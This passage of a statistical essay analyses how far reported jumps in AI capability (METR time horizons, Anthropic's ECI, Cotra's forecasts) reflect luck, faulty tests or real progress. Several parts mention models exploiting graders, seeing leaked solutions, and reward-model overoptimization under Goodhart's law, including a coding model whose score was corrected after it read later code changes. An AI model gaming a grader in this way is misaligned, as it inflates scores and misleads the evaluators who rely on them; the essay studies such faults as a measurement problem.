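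Exponential tails are a borderline case, and they can arise when gains are measured in doublings. Suppose the chance of overstating a horizon by at least a factor of k falls as 1/k. That tail is heavy in minutes but only exponential in doublings. As y grows, the ratio f(y − θ)/f(y) then settles at 2 to the power θ instead of 1. With a normal prior and τ = 1, the estimate levels off at 0.69 doublings above the forecast instead of returning to it. Andrade and O'Hagan proved a general version of this result for errors that multiply the true value, and describe the outlier as only partly rejected.

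### A model with occasional gross errors

Student-t noise allows for extreme errors but doesn't explain them. A two-part statistical model separates ordinary noise from failed evaluations, which can have causes such as a scoring fault, leaked answers or a grader that the AI model has exploited. For example, according to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the developer of this open coding model corrected its score on SWE-bench Verified from 81.4% to 76.2%, because outdated test software had let the model read later changes to the code it was supposed to fix.

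Verdinelli and Wasserman (1991) analyse this kind of model, which statisticians call a contaminated normal, and consider the Student-t as an alternative. Let q be the share of evaluations with a gross error and G the standard deviation of the noise in those evaluations. The odds that a particular report contains a gross error are

q/(1 − q) × √((τ² + σ²)/(τ² + G²)) × exp(½(y − m)² × [1/(τ² + σ²) − 1/(τ² + G²)])

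The square root is below 1 because gross errors spread over a wide range and seldom land on any particular value. The exponential starts at 1 and rises very fast as the reported gain moves away from the forecast. The analyst estimates the gain by applying the weight formula once with σ and once with G, then averaging the two answers using the probability of a gross error.

In the next table, τ and σ are still 1 and the forecast is zero. One evaluation in 20 has a gross error, with G = 5. These values are invented.

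| Reported gain | Probability of a gross error | Estimated gain | Estimate if gross errors never happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 10% | 1.36 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 37% | 1.32 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 82% | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 98% | 0.28 | 3.0 |
| 8 | Over 99.9% | 0.31 | 4.0 |

As the reported gain increases from 3 to 6, the most likely explanation changes from ordinary luck to a broken evaluation. Above 6, the estimate slowly rises again because even a broken evaluation contains a little information under this model. Gross errors in the model also lower scores as often as they raise them. Leaked answers and exploited graders only raise scores, which would roughly double the odds that a large reported gain comes from a gross error.

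These probabilities depend on the normal prior, under which a true gain of 5 is almost impossible. With a Student-t prior of the same scale and three degrees of freedom, the probability that a reported gain of 5 comes from a gross error falls from 82% to 29%.

### What a second test adds

A second measurement can change the conclusion only if it would not repeat a fault in the first. Suppose the first measured gain was 5 doublings and the prior is again a normal distribution. A separately built test has its own 5% chance of a gross error, while a rerun of the original test repeats any fault exactly and changes only the ordinary noise.

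| Second result | Probability that the first report had a gross error | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 0.60 |
| 5 on a separate test | 27% | 2.63 |
| 1 on a separate test | 88% | 0.76 |
| 5 on a rerun of the original test | 97% | 0.29 |

An extreme gain is much more believable if a separate test gives the same result, since two unrelated faults would rarely produce the same number. If a rerun of the original test gives a second score of 5, ordinary luck was not the cause. That leaves a very large true gain or a fault, and a fault is far more likely under a normal prior, so the rerun makes the gain less believable.

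The second test in this example measures the same true gain as the first. Real tests cover somewhat different skills, so a lower score on another test may mean only that the improvement was narrow.

### Priors that leave large gains alone

If analysts trust the measurements but expect occasional breakthroughs, they need a prior that treats small and large surprises differently. *The horseshoe estimator for sparse signals* (Carvalho, Polson and Scott, 2010) proposes one. Each true gain has a normal prior with its own standard deviation, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution (a half-Cauchy). When the noise and the overall scale both equal 1, the share of a surprise that the estimate removes has a U-shaped prior, with most of the probability near 0 and 1, which gives the horseshoe its name. Under this prior, most gains should be almost exactly as forecast and a few should be far from the forecast.

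With σ = 1 and an overall scale of 0.1, the horseshoe prior shrinks a reported gain of 1 to 0.07, 2 to 0.25, 4 to 3.1, and 8 to 7.7. Carvalho and colleagues proved that the amount removed has an upper limit and approaches zero for very large reported gains. By contrast, an exponential prior strict enough to suppress small surprises also cuts more from real breakthroughs.

*Default Bayesian analysis with global-local shrinkage priors* (2015) considers one observation of 10 among others that are pure noise with σ = 1. Shrinking every observation by the same factor reduces the 10 to about 5, while heavy-tailed priors leave it close to 10. The exact form of the prior matters less than its tail. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) proves the limit on shrinkage for a broad class of heavy-tailed priors and notes that a normal prior has no such limit, even when analysts estimate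 its variance from the data.

Heavy-tailed priors have been used in online experiments, where companies show two versions of a product to different users. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes a Student-t prior with only 1.3 degrees of freedom, close to the best fit for experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing. With this prior, if adopting a change costs as much as a 0.01% gain in quality is worth, a company should adopt it when the measured gain is at least 2.39 standard errors. A cost five times higher raises that threshold only to 3.61, because the estimate keeps most of a very large gain.

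The horseshoe still assumes normal noise, which makes it dangerous when gross errors happen. It turns a report of 8 into an estimate of 7.7 whether the report is accurate or faulty.

### Selecting on a score with heavy-tailed errors

How much true improvement does stricter selection bring when releases are chosen for their high scores? *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) answered this question while studying the training of language models. Developers often train a model to earn a high score from a reward model, a second AI system that predicts which answers people would prefer. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

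One of their theorems concerns the average true value among cases whose total score, true value plus error, is above a threshold t. It makes four assumptions:

- The true value and the error are independent.
- The true value has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. Two errors added together exceed a very high level about twice as often as one error does, because a single extreme error is usually responsible.
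- The true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. For some power p above 1, tᵖ times the chance of a true value above t, divided by the chance of an error above t, approaches zero.

Under these assumptions, the average true value of the selected cases approaches the average of all cases as the threshold t rises. The example with a normal prior and Student-t noise meets all four assumptions. Releases with a measured gain above 2 doublings have an average true gain of 0.91. Raising the threshold to 5 lowers that average to 0.63, and raising it to 16 lowers it to 0.19.

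Kwa and colleagues also proved a converse. If true values have no upper bound, and the error is independent of them and has a tail that falls faster than any exponential, as a normal error's does, then the average true value rises without limit. The scores of the two reward models they tested were mostly consistent with light tails. Heavy-tailed error is therefore a possibility to check for in each case.

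The weakest assumption is that a measure's error is independent of the true value. A commenter on the original forum post objected that measures usually fail because they behave differently in unfamiliar situations, not because of independent noise. The objection also applies to AI tests, since a more capable model may be better at finding flaws in a grader.

Light-tailed error is not enough to make an extreme gain believable if the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and only those between −1 and 1 are measured with error, which is normal with mean zero. Nearly all very high scores come from cases in that range with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true value of the selected cases approaches 0 as the selection threshold rises. A direct calculation gives a limit of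 1, because cases near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score. With either limit, stricter selection eventually stops helping.

"Catastrophic" here means no better than not selecting at all. Another commenter pointed out that selection started from that point, so the theorem does not predict that selection will make things worse.

### Which tail is heavier in practice

A few dozen releases are too few to answer this question, partly because extreme reports are rare. In both mixed cases in the opening table, about 2% of reports are more than 5 doublings from the forecast, so a record of 30 releases would have a 56% chance of containing no such report.

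Measuring thousands of releases once each could reveal a heavy tail, but not whether it comes from the true gains or the noise. In that example, a normal prior with Student-t noise and a Student-t prior with normal noise produce exactly the same distribution of reported gains, because a reported gain is the sum of the true gain and the noise, and the order of addition doesn't matter. Error bars of different widths can provide a clue, since heavy-tailed noise that scales with them would put more of the extreme reports among the less precise measurements. This clue can fail when answers have leaked, because a leak can distort a precise test as easily as a noisy one.

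Repeated measurements of the same quantity separate measurement error from real variation, because the true value cancels out of the difference between them. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2017) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. If errors were normal, two results would differ by more than five standard errors less than once in a million comparisons. They did in 2.0% of comparisons in medicine, 2.4% in particle physics and 12% between laboratories. Student-t distributions with roughly two to three degrees of freedom fitted most of the main datasets.

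Some of the errors were enormous. One laboratory reported a radioactivity level of 139,352 for a water sample whose true level was about 31. Care seems to help. Bailey found about ten degrees of freedom, much closer to a normal distribution, for basic physical standards measured by six experienced national laboratories. AI evaluation is younger than these fields, so a reader has little reason to assume that it produces extreme errors less often.

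Evidence from online experiments is mixed on whether to believe extreme gains. Azevedo and colleagues cite data from Bing, Facebook and eBay as evidence that true effects have heavy tails. They assume normally distributed noise, which is reasonable for sampling luck in experiments with millions of users but leaves out faults in the experiments. *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test* draws on its author's reviews of surprising results at Microsoft and Airbnb, and estimates that about nine in ten of the extreme results he challenged had a problem that invalidated them. Both accounts could be right if companies discard most faulty experiments before anyone fits a prior. Azevedo and colleagues also describe splitting an experiment's users into two random groups, which can expose luck but not a fault that affects both groups.

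For AI releases, the most useful comparison is between tests with different questions, graders and software. Evaluators can also look for faults by reading how a model reached its answers and checking whether it could have seen the solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes running that test without network access and deleting each project's later history, so that models cannot look up the human solution. If precautions like these cut the share of gross errors from 5% to 0.5%, the probability that one caused a report of 5 doublings falls from 82% to 31%, even with a normal prior. A real gain is more likely still if there was a reason to expect a jump before seeing the score, such as the larger size of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

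## Did large reported gains hold up when measured again?

Retesting the same two models doesn't change their true gain but brings new noise, so a measured gain that was mostly luck should shrink. Testing a later model also brings new noise, but that model has a true gain of its own. Comparing results from different tests can reveal a flaw that affects only one of them.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's existing runs using other statistical models, and ErnestScribbler did so using other human task times. Neither analysis counts as measuring again, because any luck in the original runs remained.

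### METR's revised horizons

In January 2026 METR published new horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Four of them had set records when METR first measured them. The table gives their horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals.

| Release | First horizon | Revised horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
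| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

Every revised horizon lies inside the first interval. The gains between the models, in doublings, changed a good deal more.

| Gain | First measurement | Revised measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 to o3 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 | 1.07 | 0.58 |
| Total | 2.4 | 2.4 |

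Opus 4.5 had the largest gain before the revision and the smallest after it, even though its own horizon rose by 11%. Its gain over GPT-5 nearly halved because GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, or 0.63 doublings. That increase also raised GPT-5's gain over o3, since an error in one release's horizon shifts the gains before and after it by equal amounts in opposite directions. The total gain from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.5 barely changed because it depends only on those two releases' horizons.

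Shrinkage toward the average would have worked well here. Replacing all three initial gains with their average of 0.79 doublings would have cut the total squared error against the revised gains by 75%. Shrinking them halfway toward METR's trend since 2023 would have cut it by only 6%. The trend implied a gain of only 0.3 doublings for o3, because OpenAI released it seven weeks after Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7. Both the initial and revised measurements of o3's gain were far higher.

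Three gains are very little evidence, and other model pairs in the same data show different results. The gain from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 held up almost completely, going from 1.75 doublings to 1.66. The largest of all these gains, from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to Sonnet 3.7, grew from 2.7 doublings to 4.1 because the revision cut the older model's horizon by 57%.

The revision also changed what METR was measuring. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or the human time of 53 others. It generally removed or edited a task because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily exploit the task. Some of the changes in the horizons therefore come from repairs to the test and a different mix of difficulty, and would have appeared even without noise in either measurement.

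### How shared tasks hide luck

Of the 228 tasks in the new set, 155 came from the old one, 102 of them unchanged. If Opus 4.5 happened to suit those tasks, it had much the same advantage in both measurements. The weight formula can allow for this. If the noise in the two measurements has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the second reading should on average be

m + (y − m) × (τ² + ρσ₁σ₂)/(τ² + σ₁²)

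where y is the first reading. With entirely separate tasks, ρ is zero and the formula gives the ordinary shrunken estimate. As ρ rises, more of the first reading's luck reappears in the second.

For the gain from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the earlier calculation used an expected gain of 1.17 doublings, with τ = 0.5 and σ₁ = 1.0, and shrank the reported 1.75 to 1.28. METR's revised intervals imply a σ₂ of about 0.67. If the overlap in tasks gives the two readings' errors a correlation of 0.7, which is a guess, the expected second reading is 1.50. The actual reading was 1.66, and the difference is small compared with the noise. The fall of only 0.09 doublings from the first reading therefore does not rule out that luck explains four-fifths of the amount by which the reported gain exceeded the expected one.

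The revised horizons are therefore only weak evidence for or against shrinkage. They are not enough to conclude that Opus 4.5's gain over Opus 4 was real or that its gain over GPT-5 was mainly luck.

### Running the old tasks again

METR's comparison of its old and new testing software also serves as a repeat measurement. Five models attempted the same set of old tasks under both, so their results could differ only through chance variation in their answers and any effect of the software. The table gives the gains in doublings, with the models in order of release.

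| Gain | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to Sonnet 3.7 | 2.61 | 3.30 |
| Sonnet 3.7 to o3 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| o3 to Sonnet 4.5 | 0.38 | 1.07 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 1.24 | 0.72 |

The gain from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 fell by 42%, mostly because Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by 0.43 doublings when METR measured it again. Opus 4.5's horizon fell by only a tenth of a doubling, from 289 minutes to 270. In METR's other comparison too, Opus 4.5 roughly repeated its own result, and its gain shrank mainly because its predecessor did better the second time. The old score affects the gain as much as the new one does, though reporters covering a record tend to ask whether the new score is reliable.

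The typical change in horizon across the five models was 0.36 doublings. If random variation in the models' answers caused all of it, that variation would give a single measurement a standard error of about 0.25 doublings. But the software caused some of the change, since GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the old system. METR's published intervals are wider than this because they also cover random variation in the choice of tasks, which doesn't change when the same tasks are rerun.

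### The November 2026 update

Separating real ability from luck in the tasks requires new tasks, especially long ones. Kinniment and colleagues added such tasks in METR's update of 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

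That pace falls between METR's two earlier estimates on the January tasks, 4.3 months for the trend since 2023 and 2.9 months for the trend since 2024. Rapid growth therefore continued on a set of tasks that could measure higher levels of capability. But a trend can hold even if an individual gain along it was partly luck.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the obvious case to check, because shrinkage with smoothing lowered its reported horizon from 12 hours to 8.9. Counting back from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of "about a week" gives a rough estimate to compare with these figures. If a week means 40 working hours and the two releases were about seven months apart, a doubling time of 3.6 months implies that the leading horizon was 10.4 hours when Opus 4.6 was released. This is between the reported and shrunken figures, and a slightly different reading of "about a week" would move it closer to one or the other.

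Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, as Faisal notes, so a model measured on both sets could get a different horizon because of the estimates alone. It would be fairest to test both releases on the new set and compare the gains on the two sets, because errors shared by both releases would cancel.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after releasing Opus 4.6. Anthropic tracks its own progress with an internal version of the ECI, built from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. In the model's system card, which describes the developer's tests, Anthropic split this record of progress at an earlier release and fitted a line to each part. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the card's method, lists the results for three dividing points.

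| Dividing point | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio of 4.28 is the least reliable because its later line covers only two months. One point of luck in Mythos Preview's score changes that line's slope by about six points a year. With either of the other dividing points, the same luck has less than half the effect. Quoting only the highest of these three estimates from the same data would also be an example of the winner's curse.

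Mythos Preview's score had a wide error bar because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Other reasonable selections of benchmarks could also have made it look stronger or weaker. The large reported gain came with large noise, as with METR's longest horizons.

Nine days later, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7. In the system card, Anthropic fitted a line to its eight leading models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line, within the error bars, while Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it.

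Opus 4.7's ordinary score does not show whether Mythos Preview's 5.8-point gain over the trend was real or luck, even though an extreme score followed by an ordinary one resembles regression to the mean. Opus 4.7 is a different and less capable model, and its score contains none of the noise in Mythos Preview's score. If Mythos Preview really was 5.8 points better than the trend, perhaps because it was a larger model, an Opus model from the same month could still have been on the old trend line. It could just as easily have been there if the whole 5.8 points were luck.

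A different explanation is that all of Anthropic's models had immediately started to improve much faster. Opus 4.7 should then have scored well above the line too, so its ordinary score makes this explanation less likely. The score provides little evidence about a delayed acceleration, because Mythos Preview was announced only nine days before Opus 4.7 and had almost no time after that to help build it, although Anthropic staff may have used Mythos Preview internally before the announcement.

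Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of its slope calculation because the model did not set a new record. Fitting a trend only to records favours models with lucky scores, which can make the newest part of the trend too steep.

Testing Mythos Preview itself on new, harder benchmarks would have directly checked whether its reported gains held up. METR measured an early version in May, but METR's tasks were too short for a precise estimate.

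Without a repeat measurement, the weight formula's estimate depends mostly on the prior. Suppose the error in Mythos Preview's distance from the line was 3 points. If true scores typically differ from the line by 2 points, w is 0.31 and the estimated lead is 1.8 points. If a much larger model could plausibly differ from it by 4 points, w is 0.64 and the estimated lead is 3.7 points. These values are illustrative, but the known difference in size is a good reason to prefer the wider, 4-point prior.

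### What later models showed

Later releases could help to separate luck from lasting progress. Three possibilities make different predictions for the year from October 2025 to October 2026:

- If luck produced the whole lead of Mythos Preview, later models should return to the old line, and the pace over the year should be close to the old one.
- If there was one real jump of 5.8 points, the year's progress should be 19.4 points instead of 13.6, or 1.4 times the old pace. A line fitted through releases spread evenly over the year would exaggerate this to about 1.6, because the jump came in the middle.
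- If the trend itself became steeper, the ratio should stay high as more models arrive.

Later system cards suggest that the gains were not pure luck. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model. Including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9 times. A single jump could explain the first figure and perhaps the second, but it explains the third less well. Mowshowitz argues that only the internal models rule out a single jump.

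These later results make it more likely that Mythos Preview was truly above the old line, but they do not remeasure its lead. Later models could have been much better even if Mythos Preview's own score was too high. All the estimates come from an index that relies heavily on Anthropic's private benchmarks, so a bias toward skills that Anthropic trains for could look like a faster trend.

Two of the internal models provide something close to a repeat measurement. dprkay noticed that each has the same date as a public model and took each pair to be versions of one underlying model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points. If the models in each pair were equally capable, that difference would imply a random error of about 1.2 points in each score. The true error could be lower, because further training may have improved one of the versions, or higher, because both took many of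 the same tests and would share any luck in the choice of questions. An error of 1.2 points is much smaller than the 5.8-point lead, but Mythos Preview's error was probably larger because few benchmarks were hard enough for it in April.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

The strongest case against shrinking new gains toward an old trend is METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. A reader who still expected the old pace of 7 ECI points in six months, and gave the new measurement a weight of 0.5, would shrink a correctly measured gain of 14 points to 10.5.

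A prior can also be wrong because it is too narrow. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. As an illustration, if we treat Greenblatt's range and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times as 90% intervals on a logarithmic scale, the prior is so much narrower than the measurement that the measurement's weight, w, is 0.02 and the combined estimate is 1.24. Someone who believed the narrow prior and applied the formula would have dismissed nearly all of the evidence for acceleration, whereas METR's investigators changed their minds.

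METR's figure, however, is a judgment based on many kinds of internal evidence rather than a single noisy measurement, so its range already includes some of the investigators' prior expectations. Shrinking it again could count those expectations twice. Outsiders cannot correct for this because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence.

The possible error matters most near a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. If the best estimate is exactly twice the earlier rate and the uncertainty is about equal on both sides, the chance that the true rate exceeds the threshold is only about half, and any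 shrinkage toward the earlier rate lowers that chance. A probability of about half is still high for an event that calls for precautions.

### Cotra's two forecasts

Cotra's forecasts show that extrapolating an old trend can fail even when the forecaster allows for some acceleration. On 14 January 2026, when Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, she predicted what the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because recent progress might have been faster than that trend, she raised her median to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours.

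Anthropic released Opus 4.6 three weeks later, and METR measured its horizon at about 12 hours. On 5 March Cotra wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because she knew METR had few long tasks.

Shrinking Opus 4.6's reported horizon would not have corrected the January forecast. The table projects the reported and shrunken horizons to 31 December using each of METR's three doubling-time estimates.

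| Doubling time | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 8.9 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 38 hours | 28 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 68 hours | 51 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 156 hours | 115 hours |

If growth continues at the pace since 2023, even the shrunken horizon gives a year-end forecast above Cotra's 80th percentile of 40 hours. Shrinkage changes each forecast by about a quarter, while the choice of trend changes it by a factor of four, so noise in one model's score mattered much less than uncertainty about the slope.

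Based on the November update, the result may fall between Cotra's two forecasts. If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours in September and horizons continued to double every 3.6 months, the leading horizon at the end of December would be roughly 80 hours. Her January median would then be too low by a factor of more than three, and her March guess would be somewhat too high. The comparison is approximate because she was forecasting results on tasks like METR's old ones, and the new set includes more open-ended work.

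Cotra based her March revision on both METR's horizon and projects in which AI agents had built a web browser and a C compiler and converted a large game to run on a different system. Each project would take people weeks or months. The projects were unusually well specified, and people choose to publicise successes, so they are a biased sample of what the agents could do. But their success could not have been due to luck in METR's choice of tasks.

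### Agreement between tests

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures but not on WeirdML V2, a machine learning test that models take without external tools. If each of the three had an independent 5% chance of showing an acceleration by luck, the chance of all three doing so would be 1 in 8,000.

The three measures provide weaker evidence than three independent ones would, because they cover similar skills and many of the same models. Epoch AI notes that they concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Developers have trained models heavily on such problems. Even if the acceleration on these measures is real, it may be much smaller in other kinds of work.

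The WeirdML V2 result does not show that the other results were noise, because the tests could disagree for at least two other reasons. Developers had not focused their recent training on WeirdML's kind of task, so progress on it may really have been slower. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, which made a change of pace hard to detect.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 differ in skills in a way that a single score doesn't show. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166, 2 points above Fable 5.1's 164. On the version of the index limited to software engineering, GPT-6 Astra scored 164, 3 points below Fable 5.1's 167. GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics version. Noise may explain part of the 2-point and 3-point differences, since both are small, but the two models could also get exactly the same scores if measured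 again.

Informal reports from Anthropic's staff are also consistent with a doubling of the overall pace of progress. Staff said internal models sped up their work about twelve times, slightly more than Cotra calculated a doubling would require. Overall progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the pace. Finding better methods also takes computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers' work would have to speed up by the square of the improvement in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this to around ten because new ideas become harder to find as progress speeds up.

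The closeness of ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can misjudge how much a tool helps them, and Cotra says that much higher or lower figures are plausible. But staff reports don't depend on benchmark questions, so leaked questions or a scoring fault in the index could not have affected them directly.

Results from everyday work agree less well with the charts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at an 80% success rate, based on data OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks, with METR horizons converted from models' ECI scores. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. By Faisal's account, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

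A factor of 33 is about five doublings, far too large for luck in METR's measurements to explain. The main reason is probably that the tasks differ. Faisal reports that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks its employees assigned them than on METR's original tasks, whose results are easier to check. Requests that no model could fulfil can also greatly lower an 80% horizon. If more than a fifth of short requests were impossible, even a perfect model would have no 80% horizon.

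If that factor stayed constant, it would cancel out of every gain, and the charts would still show the correct pace of progress. Naam argues that it is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. This compares real work with an extrapolation, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. To find out whether gains on METR's tasks carry over to everyday work, a company would have to test two successive releases on the same sample of its employees' tasks and compare the gain between them with the gain on METR's tasks.
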